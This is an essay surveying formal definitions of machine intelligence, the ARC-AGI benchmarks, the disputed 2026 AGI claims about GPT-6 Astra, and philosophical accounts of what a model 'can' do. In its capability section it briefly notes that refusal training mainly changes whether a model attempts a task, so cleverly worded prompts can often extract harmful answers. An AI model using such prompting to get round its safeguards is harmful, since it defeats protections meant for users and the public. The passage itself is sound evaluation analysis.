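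*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that an agent misled by a bad choice of machine can partly recover by exploring more. That may help someone build a better agent, but it doesn't determine which machine should be used to calculate the scores.

### Two attempts at a usable test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed a test for people, animals and machines that an examiner could stop at any time and that would give a more accurate score the longer it ran. They saw that drawing environments at random according to the 2007 weights would not work. By their estimate, the sixteen or so environments of at most four bits would carry about 95% of the weight, and many of those would not distinguish between agents because they give the same reward whatever the agent does.

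Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test therefore uses a finite sample of environments that meet two conditions. The agent must always be able to affect its future rewards within a set number of steps, which rules out environments with a heaven or a hell. Rewards must run from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must average zero. They also replaced K with a computable measure that penalizes environments that respond slowly. The test starts with very simple environments and very little time, perhaps a microsecond. It moves to harder environments when the agent succeeds and to easier ones when it fails.

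This makes the test finite but leaves out situations that matter in life, such as mistakes that no later action can repair. Ordinary draughts fails the first condition too, since a player can reach a position where every move loses. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest fixing this by giving more points for losing later. They argue that the choice of reference machine, which the tester still has to make, matters less as the sample grows. They left experiments for later.

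In *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, a master's thesis supervised by Hernández-Orallo, Insa Cabrera (2011) set out to check whether the scores of people and of Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm, would differ as much as their real intelligence does. Legg and Veness describe related early experiments by Insa Cabrera and colleagues in which people did no better than Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments, whose patterns were simple and random, suited algorithms better than people. One could instead accept the result and conclude that people have little universal intelligence, a possibility the 2007 paper had allowed. But most readers would take it as evidence against the test's construct validity, and they would be judging the formal definition by their ordinary idea of intelligence.

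Legg and Veness built their own approximation, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. They used random programs in BF, a language with eight symbols, as environments. Short programs turn up more often at random, so simple environments count for more without anyone having to calculate K. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond, and replaced the limit on total reward with rewards between −100 and 100 over a fixed number of rounds.

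With 100,000 rounds per environment, the agents finished in the order that Legg and Veness expected. Random choice scored zero, followed in ascending order by a program that tracks the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a workable approximation to AIXI. MC-AIXI learns slowly and lost its advantage with fewer rounds, so the ranking holds only for a stated number of rounds. Small changes to the machine, such as adding symbols or reordering outputs, made no qualitative difference.

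This supports the measure only mildly, because all the agents were small learning programs, several of them variants of each other, and Legg and Veness tried only one reference machine. They also could not understand many of the environment programs that were about 30 symbols long. It would take separate evidence to show that success in such environments is related to success at a job.

### Should simple environments count for more?

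Legg and Veness mention that a tester could use a very complex reference machine that resembles the real world, so that each challenge would be as likely in the test as in life. Choosing a machine is then much the same as choosing tasks for a benchmark, except that simplicity is supposed to provide a neutral reason for the choice, which some theorists deny.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Michael Timothy Bennett offers a formal alternative in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023). When several hypotheses fit the examples, Bennett recommends the "weakest", the one compatible with the largest number of possible cases, however long its description. Bennett proves that, if all tasks are equally likely, no other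 rule does at least as well on every task and better on some. In experiments with binary arithmetic, the weakest hypotheses generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest.

The proof is a good reason not to treat brevity as the mark of intelligence, but it too depends on an assumption about which tasks are likely. Tasks can be equally likely only relative to some vocabulary for stating them, so the choice of vocabulary partly replaces the choice of reference machine. Bennett ties the vocabulary to how a system is physically built, which makes the choice less arbitrary but makes systems that are built differently harder to compare.

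### Chollet's definition

All the scores so far depend on how well an agent performs, regardless of what went into making it. Leike and Hutter observe that an agent could do well on the Legg-Hutter measure by memorising what AIXI would do for some number of initial steps. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objected to measures that reward this kind of stored skill. He argued that designers can produce almost any level of skill at a given task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, and defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

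Chollet's formula averages over a range of tasks and over the different courses of training that bring a system to a required level of skill. Leaving out the weights, each case contributes

generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience).

Prior knowledge is the relevant information a system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it picks up during training. Generalisation difficulty is high when the best solution to the training examples reveals little about how to solve the task itself. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at a new card game, one after ten games and the other after ten thousand, the first is more intelligent.

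All three quantities are defined through lengths of shortest programs, so Chollet's formula is also uncomputable and requires a reference machine. It also depends on the range of tasks, which Chollet intended to be roughly the range that people can handle. Limiting the tasks this way gives up on a universal scale so that people can interpret the comparisons.

### What the ARC tests estimate

Chollet published the definition with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each task shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts. Every task has a different rule, and none requires language or facts about the world. The tasks assume only "core knowledge",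 such as the idea of an object and simple counting, which children typically have before age four.

Two people who tried ARC-AGI-1's private tasks scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder tasks, and its designers kept only those that at least two members of the public had solved.

ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls and the goal. *Schema* (2026), a paper about a system that plays the games, reports that there are 25 public games, 55 that the organisers use for their own evaluations and 55 reserved for competitions.

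The tests cover the terms of Chollet's formula unevenly.

| Term | ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill reached | Share of tasks solved | Levels completed |
| Experience during the test | Fixed at a few examples | Counted in actions |
| Knowledge and training beforehand | Useful knowledge limited by design, amount not measured | Same |
| Generalisation difficulty | Not calculated; designers rely on new tasks and human trials | Same |

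The most important missing measurement is of a system's knowledge and training. Designing tasks around core knowledge limits which facts are useful, but developers can still give a system a great deal of relevant practice. NVARC, the winner of the 2025 competition, scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 and relied heavily on artificially generated training data. CompressARC, a tiny network that starts from scratch on each puzzle, scored 4%. NVARC is better at the tasks, but it is unclear which system is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, because the score covers only part of the numerator and almost none of the denominator.

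Chollet and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. They think the reasoning of current models still depends on how much knowledge of a field the models have absorbed, and they warn that this has produced new forms of contamination, even though the official test tasks are private.

### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to the definition because its score includes the experience that a system needs within each game. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), compares the number of actions the system takes on a level with a human baseline. As *VISTA* (2026), another paper on systems that play the games, writes it out, the score for a completed level is

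(human actions ÷ system's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

An unfinished level scores zero. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A system that takes 9 reaches the maximum of 115%. Later levels count for more in a game's total, according to *Schema*. Squaring the ratio of baseline actions to actions taken, capping the score at 115% and giving later levels more weight are reasonable choices, but none of them follows from Chollet's definition.

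The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The players came from a group of about 500 members of the public, whom the organisers did not select for skill at puzzles. Because the median excludes people who gave up, "human efficiency" on a level that many players fail means the efficiency of the more successful players.

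The score also leaves out computing time and prior training. A system may spend hours computing between two moves, or train beforehand on thousands of similar games, without losing a point. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, reports the cost of each run separately. It had expected the number of actions to distinguish people from AI, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer than the baseline on 96% of levels in one set-up. The claim that this model learns these games in fewer moves than the median successful player is well specified and well supported. A claim that it acquires skills more efficiently than people, in Chollet's sense, would need an estimate of what it knew beforehand. It would also need a wider range of tasks because, as ARC Prize acknowledges, the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

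### What an unusable ideal is good for

Legg and Hutter defend their definition by comparing it with the mathematical definition of randomness. An infinite sequence of digits is random if it has no pattern that any program could exploit. Nobody can check for every pattern, so statisticians use a limited set of tests. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a sequence that passed them all despite having an obvious pattern, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter conclude that researchers should define the ideal first and then keep improving the tests.

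This is a good argument against defining reasoning as a high score on a particular benchmark. An ideal also suggests how to improve a test. Both definitions favour unfamiliar tasks over familiar ones, and Chollet's gives designers a reason to record what a system learned before the test. But the comparison with randomness doesn't hold for the choice of reference machine. A translator adds a fixed number of bits, which doesn't affect whether an infinite sequence is random, but two bits were enough to reverse the order of agents A and B. Testers who approximate universal intelligence on different machines may therefore be aiming at different things, unlike testers who approximate randomness.

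An equation makes it easier to locate disagreement about how much each environment should count. Anyone who averages a model's scores in law, chemistry and chess has also chosen weights for them, often without giving a reason. With an explicit formula, a critic can change the weights and check whether the ranking of models stays the same.

The mathematics cannot show that the quantity deserves the name "intelligence". Legg and Hutter argue that their measure is valid because their informal definition is reasonable and they formalised it faithfully. Someone who thinks intelligence requires understanding, or should include the ability to get on with other people, can reject the informal definition without finding a mistake in the equation.

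Suppose a company announced that its model had more universal intelligence than the average person. To make this claim testable, the company would have to specify a reference machine, a method of sampling environments, a number of rounds and a comparison group of people. An outsider could then repeat the test and might well confirm the result. If the reference machine were BF, the company would have shown that its model collects more reward than people do from short random programs. A customer would still need to know how that relates to the work the model is supposed to do.

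## Can the claim that AGI has arrived be checked?

The executives who announced in September 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived relied on neither an equation nor a test. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

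Before the launch, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* and said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise. He now thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". This is a prediction about public opinion, like Turing's that people would come to speak of machines thinking, so a pollster could check it.

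Huang gave no definition in September, though he had accepted one in March. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him then whether an AI could start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion, and Huang answered that AGI was already here (Fortune, 2026). In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) notes that the September post did not mention this benchmark. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that such a company remains "a hypothetical" until somebody sees one. TechSpot reported that Huang had called the AGI milestone senseless on an earnings call shortly before the post. Nvidia made the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, and it invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). Huang's financial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make the claim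 false.

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, examined both statements a week after the launch in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Huang specified only the system, which is one of six things a testable claim must specify. Brockman was unsure even which system his claim was about, and told reporters only that the arrival of AGI "might be about this model".

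### What counts as the achievement

Other people have defined AGI, and their definitions differ mainly in what a system has to achieve.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ..." (quoted in Hanna and Bender's *The Myth of AGI*, 2025). This definition doesn't specify which occupations count, how much supervision the system may have, or how much the work may cost. OpenAI has also used a looser definition, systems that are generally smarter than humans, cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). A system that needs a person to watch it all day could meet the looser definition but not the charter's.

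Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a grid, "Levels of AGI", that separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can handle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes its five levels, which run from "emerging" to "superhuman" and correspond to human percentiles. The DeepMind researchers rated the leading language models of the time "Emerging AGI". They thought the next level, "Competent AGI", matched what most people had previously meant by AGI. The grid gives a system a position instead of a yes-or-no answer, but the researchers supplied only requirements for a future set of tests.

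The most detailed definition comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines an AGI as a system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its mental skills. To make this measurable, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built over a century by studying which test scores rise and fall together. They chose ten broad abilities from the theory, weighted each at 10%, and divided each into narrower abilities with tasks adapted from tests for people. A system that passes everything scores 100%, which is AGI under this definition.

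| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

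The separate rows are more informative than the total. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Its total of 57% does not mean that it was 57% of the way to AGI, because weighting the abilities equally was a choice. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a severe weakness in one ability usually impairs a person's functioning as a whole, and that an AI's score should reflect this. Under the original rule, a model with full marks in nine abilities and zero in the tenth gets 90%, but it would get zero if the tester multiplied the ten results instead of adding them.

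A score of 100% shows that a system has the usual human set of abilities, which is more than generality requires. A well-educated adult who is deaf could not score above 90%, but nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that their score does not directly predict automation, so a system could reach 100% without meeting the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

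For Chollet, as the previous section explained, the achievement is learning new skills efficiently, and the ARC tests measure part of it.

The easiest definition to meet requires breadth alone. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president who argued in 2023, together with the computer scientist Peter Norvig, that AGI had already arrived. Agüera y Arcas points out that the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. Users could give them an open-ended range of tasks, including some for which nobody had directly trained them. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, disagrees. He thinks a truly intelligent system would reason better than people after reading far less than they do.

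### One model, several verdicts

Astra gets a different verdict under each of these definitions, and in most cases the evidence runs out before the verdict is clear.

| Definition | Evidence about GPT-6 Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth alone (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Does open-ended tasks in many fields | AGI, like its predecessors |
| OpenAI's charter | Benchmark scores, but no evidence that it outperforms people at most paid work | Undecided |
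| DeepMind's levels | No agreed set of tests | At least "Emerging", otherwise undecided |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No score on the project's website in August 2026, shortly before the launch | Undecided |
| Chollet | Very efficient at the ARC-AGI-3 games, but prior training unmeasured | Not established |
| Huang's $1 billion company | No known case | Not established |

Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, according to OpenAI's own figures, which the AGI Society collected. To draw a conclusion about "most economically valuable work" from these scores, someone would have to show that the tasks represent the work people are paid for, and then compare Astra with the people who do that work.

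Basil Halperin, an economist whom Roytburg interviewed, suggests looking at real interest rates (interest rates after inflation). By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected economic growth should add about one point to real rates. If investors expected AI to drive growth of 10% a year, real rates would be near 10%. They have risen by three or four points since 2021, which Halperin attributes partly to spending on data centres. Astra's release barely moved them. No AI company can adjust this measure to suit itself, but it reflects investors' expectations, which may be wrong. A system might also match human thinking for years before it changed the growth rate, so low rates are better evidence against an imminent economic transformation than against AGI.

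Hendrycks and colleagues list scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Astra's would depend on what the tester counts as memory. The first result to recheck would be memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero. Systems like Astra can write notes to themselves and read them later. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman said that whether a system keeps its memories in its weights or in "a scratchpad" is a detail. If the tester agrees, the notes are part of the system and Astra could gain up to ten points. If only the trained network counts, its total may be limited to 90%, however well it does on everything else. Two careful testers could therefore agree on everything Astra did and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

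Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. As the AGI Society notes, a more capable internal model had found the proof and Astra had formalised and verified it, so Astra should not be credited with the discovery.

The ARC team was more cautious than the executives. It reported that Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, and said it was not claiming AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and expected the model to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks.

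Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". His prediction is a safe one if the claim is that AI matches people at everything, because one failure would refute that claim and no number of successes could prove it. Definitions that require AI to match people at only "most" tasks avoid this problem, but testing them requires a list of tasks and a count of those at which the AI succeeds.

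### Scoring the definitions

Aguilera Briones compares the definitions in a different way, by asking whether competent evaluators could use each one to settle a dispute. There are five criteria, each with a mark of low, partial or high:

- Would evaluators agree on the outcome of a test?
- Does the definition demand breadth across fields that nobody can narrow after seeing the results?
- Does it say whether the system must set its own goals?
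- Does it specify the standard or comparison group?
- Will the same rule mean the same thing in later years?

| What counts as achievement | Clear test | Breadth | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Paid work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Position on DeepMind's grid | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
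| Human profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Aguilera Briones deliberately gives no overall score. A separate audit records who wrote a definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies it and who may change the rules.

Aguilera Briones then applies the scheme to the common argument that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the argument succeeds only if AGI means beating people at chosen tasks. It sounds stronger because "a well-educated adult" suggests the demanding test of Hendrycks and colleagues, in which a system has to match the adult across the whole range of mental tasks. This diagnosis is useful, and people who make the argument can fix the problem by saying which of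 the two tests they mean.

The marks deserve less weight. Aguilera Briones selected the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring alone, and acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other evaluators would give the same marks. Some of the marks are easy to dispute. Chollet's definition is marked "high" for having a clear test, but that mark fits the ARC benchmarks rather than the definition itself, which nobody can compute. Hendrycks and colleagues let testers supplement the set tasks with the best evaluations available at the time. This keeps the test up to date, but two testers could reach different totals even if they agreed about notes and memory.

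### Repairing the term or dropping it

One explanation for this disagreement is that AGI is an immature concept that people can repair. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a loose everyday concept with a more exact one that serves the same purpose better. Astronomers did something similar in 2006, when they voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Some people still object, but textbooks use the new definition. Hendrycks and colleagues hope AGI can be repaired in this way, and they blame unproductive debates about it on the lack of a concrete definition.

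The rival explanation is that AGI is what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept. People use words such as "art" and "democracy" to praise as well as to describe, so they can agree on every fact and still dispute what deserves the word. Aguilera Briones leans towards this view, without claiming that AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions. If this view is right, better evidence about Astra won't end the argument.

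The behaviour of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, gives the second explanation some support. He is one of the 33 people who signed the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but he answered Huang's post by citing a different standard, a list of ten tasks from a bet he had made in 2024. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, a commentary from the consultancy Forrester, describes this as moving the goalposts. Marcus could reply that Astra falls short by both standards. Even so, the definition was precise and still did not become the common standard among its own authors.

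Both explanations seem partly right. Researchers can make the narrower claims that people express with the word "AGI" specific enough to test, and have begun to do so. But measurement cannot settle which of those claims deserves the name, because that depends on whether one cares more about jobs, resemblance to human minds or learning. The question is also harder to settle than whether Pluto is a planet, because AGI has no recognised body to vote on a definition and more money depends on the answer.

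Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI already has human-level intelligence, citing success in the Turing test as part of their evidence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that such claims redefine it. They cite Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition, but it gives a scale of intelligence without marking where general intelligence begins, so we cannot use it to determine whether an AI system has reached that point.

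Part of their evidence is also out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discount AI's solutions to open mathematical problems partly because some of those problems stayed open through obscurity, which isn't true of the Riemann hypothesis. Their argument that the same answers can come from very different processes has held up better. In one study they describe, language models often rated the reliability of news sources as people did, but gave confident verdicts where people withheld judgment for lack of evidence.

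Hanna and Bender would rather stop using the term seriously. They call it a "vague signifier" that helps technology companies attract private and public money while avoiding accountability, and they advise readers to ask what social or political problems its promoters want to hide. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also called AGI "not a super useful term" earlier in 2026, as Gizmodo noted after the Astra launch. Dropping the term would do little harm to testing. The claim that Astra needs fewer moves than the median successful player in most levels of ARC-AGI-3 is clearer without the word "AGI".

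### Fixing the terms in advance

People who keep using the term "AGI" can still agree in advance on what will count. In December 2024 Marcus made his bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The loser gives money to charity, $20,000 if it is Brundage and $2,000 if it is Marcus. At those odds the bet favoured Brundage only if his chance of winning was better than about 91%.

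Four of the tasks are things that ordinary adults might do:

- follow a new film, and know when to laugh
- answer questions about a new novel
- write an accurate obituary
- learn almost any new video game within hours

Two require an expert:

- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code

The other four are at the limit of what the most able people can do:

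- write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays worthy of an Oscar
- make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

An AI that could do everything in the first two groups would complete only six tasks, and Brundage would still lose. Marcus and Brundage agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality, but failure would not be strong evidence against it. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the standard of "a well-educated adult" concrete, but very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-worthy screenplay, which is one of the tasks.

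The bet sets a date, a pass mark and a rough budget for each task of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks. It also rules out using ten completely separate systems. A panel of judges has broad discretion to interpret words such as "Pulitzer-caliber" and "reliably". After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about one task, Marcus and Brundage clarified it and made it easier. "Arbitrary" proofs now means 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, mostly limited to theorems and definitions in existing formal libraries, and the AI has to get all 20 right.

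The bet is still open, and there is little evidence of who is ahead. A short news item, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, reports that Marcus said Astra satisfies one or two of the ten. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning in response to the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, but that was in January 2025.

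The mathematical task looks closest to completion. Willison (2026) describes ten results that an early version of Astra produced on long-standing problems, for which OpenAI published Lean code, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. But the developers chose which proofs to publish, whereas the bet requires 20 out of 20. Because there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, the judges may also have to decide whether the Riemann proof counts as a "Nobel-caliber" scientific discovery. It probably doesn't qualify anyway, because Alpöge guided the work and the task allows "little or no human involvement".

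Some forecasting questions leave less to judges. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* concerns an earlier bet on slow progress. The bet's backers would win if at most one of several listed events happened by the end of 2025. One event was a score above 80% on competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark. Another was a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away without breaking any, in less than 120% of the time a person takes. Strangers could agree on whether most of the listed events had happened. The question does not mention general intelligence, though, and people could still dispute how the events relate to it.

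A resolution rule can also be exact but far too narrow. *2025 in AI predictions* records an offer by the programmer Victor Taelin to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he does. He was wrong about the date, but there is a strong case that the system that helped Alpöge with the Riemann proof is AGI by that definition, even if it cannot follow a film.

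Lawyers have also tried to define AGI, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once depended on it. According to Hanna and Bender, a leaked agreement between the companies set the test at $100 billion in profit. An accountant could apply that test, but a company could pass it by selling a mediocre product to enough people, or fail it with a brilliant model if a price war cut its profits.

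Aguilera Briones traces changes in who could decide that AGI had been reached. Under the terms in force from 2019, OpenAI reportedly made the initial determination itself. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration, but the announced terms included no public definition of AGI for the panel to use. In April 2026, without giving a reason, the companies made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones.

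Five months later, a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. According to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, uses "AGI" for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for AGI by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal reported the idea in October 2026.

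The cut-off date prevents contamination as long as the training data contains no later text, such as a modern editor's footnote to an old book. Physicists could mark the answer because they know the correct equations. But Hassabis's test still needs a rule about hints. In 1907 Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, so the system would already have it, and a tester who asked the system to extend that idea would reveal much of the solution. The test also needs to specify the number of attempts, because someone who recognises the right theory could pick it out of a million wrong ones.

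If a system trained only on text from before 1911 failed to find general relativity, the failure would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from that period than developers now use to train a language model, so the system might fail because it had too little training data. Failure also wouldn't show that the system lacked general intelligence, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 had general intelligence and didn't find the theory either. Success would be extraordinary evidence of scientific creativity, but the testers would still have to find out whether the system could do the rest of what Hassabis means by AGI.

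## What does it mean to say that a model can do something?

A system trained only on text from before 1911 might fail to find general relativity because it lacks the ability, or because the test didn't bring the ability out. Any low score is ambiguous in the same way. Evaluators seldom address this ambiguity because, as *Position* (2025) argues, they treat scores as measurements of capability without saying what a capability is.

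### Ability and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone does with it on a particular occasion. For example, people who know their own language well still garble sentences when they are tired.

Language models can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. Before a model processes a word, software splits it into chunks called tokens, so "strawberry" may arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that miscounting the letters is then more like a problem of perception than of reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from tests of whether someone understands that another person has a false belief. A model that hasn't been trained to answer questions may be unable to reply in the required format, yet still assign the correct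 answer a higher probability than the wrong one. Comparisons with people can be unfair too, because human participants often get instructions and practice trials while the model gets only the question.

Researchers disagree about what a capability is. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines it as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats it as a hidden property that explains and predicts success. If a better prompt doubles a model's score, it is natural on the first definition to say that the model has different capabilities with each prompt, whereas on the second, the model already had the capability and the new prompt only revealed it.

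### What a model would do if it tried

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin offered an account in 2024 that is closer to the second view. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts their account and summarizes it as the view that a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This adapts the conditional analysis, an old theory of human ability which holds that someone has the ability to do a thing if and only if they would do it if they tried (*Abilities*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

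Harding and Sharadin use the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries, to explain what the account has to achieve. One correct verdict could be luck, so Kevin needs to judge many vases. He may have the skill but fail because the room is badly lit. He may also get every vase right without the skill, because he has seen these vases before and memorised the answers, or because he picks out the most worn vases and those happen to be the forgeries.

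Their definition handles all three problems. It applies once the tester has chosen tasks and a rule for success. A model then has the capability if, under at least one set of background conditions, such as a prompt and a method of sampling its answers, its outputs reliably succeed across the tasks when the best explanation of each output is that it was directed at the task. "Directed at the task" replaces "trying" and doesn't require the model to have a will or intentions.

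To find out whether a model is trying, a tester changes the question. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and stay the same when the tester asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". If the user had first told the model to answer 57 to everything, its answer to 23 + 34 would still be correct, but it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34, which would show that it was following the instruction rather than adding.

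The full procedure is to run many tasks under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that fail the test of trying, and check whether the rest succeed reliably under at least one set of those conditions.

Different kinds of elicitation can change whether a model attempts a task or how likely it is to succeed when it does. Worked examples in a prompt can show the model which task to attempt, while asking it to reason step by step raises its chance of success. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly changes whether it tries, so a cleverly worded prompt can often get the harmful answer anyway.

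The account also allows for the distinction philosophers draw between general and specific abilities. In the encyclopedia's example, a trained tennis player with no racket, miles from a court, still has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability to do so there and then. Similarly, a model behind a perfect content filter may be able to write malware even though the product that contains it can't deliver any. A regulator who asks what "the model" can do needs to specify which kind of ability they mean.

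### Trouble with trying

The encyclopedia reserves the word "ability" for agents. Objects have dispositions instead, such as a glass's disposition to break when struck. Someone who denies that language models are agents could conclude that the models have only dispositions, not abilities. This matters little for testing, because dispositions can be measured too, as when chemists measure how readily salt dissolves.

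A more serious problem arises when a system cannot try to do something. Suppose a company trained a model so thoroughly against hate speech that no prompt could make it attempt any. "If it tried, it would succeed" might still be true, but it would be odd to say that the model can write hate speech. Harding and Sharadin recognise this problem and suggest requiring that the model have some action practically available to it that would lead to success. On their account, an action is more available the more likely the model is to produce an output that counts as performing it.

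The repair makes capability a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how high the probability of success must be. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) sets an explicit threshold, though for a different purpose. It counts a problem as within a model's capability if the probability of success exceeds that threshold, as out of reach if the probability is practically zero, and as on the frontier of what the model is learning if it falls in between.

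Luck also complicates claims about ability. The blog post *An argument against conditional accounts of ability* discusses a case in which the conditional analysis implies that you can save some miners and Bob can't. It objects that no useful sense of "can" separates the two of you. Both of you can do something that would in fact save the miners, but saving them isn't an option for either of you. The post extends the objection to versions of the analysis that require a high rate of success. For a language model, the corresponding difference is between being able to write a correct answer and being able to tell that it is correct.

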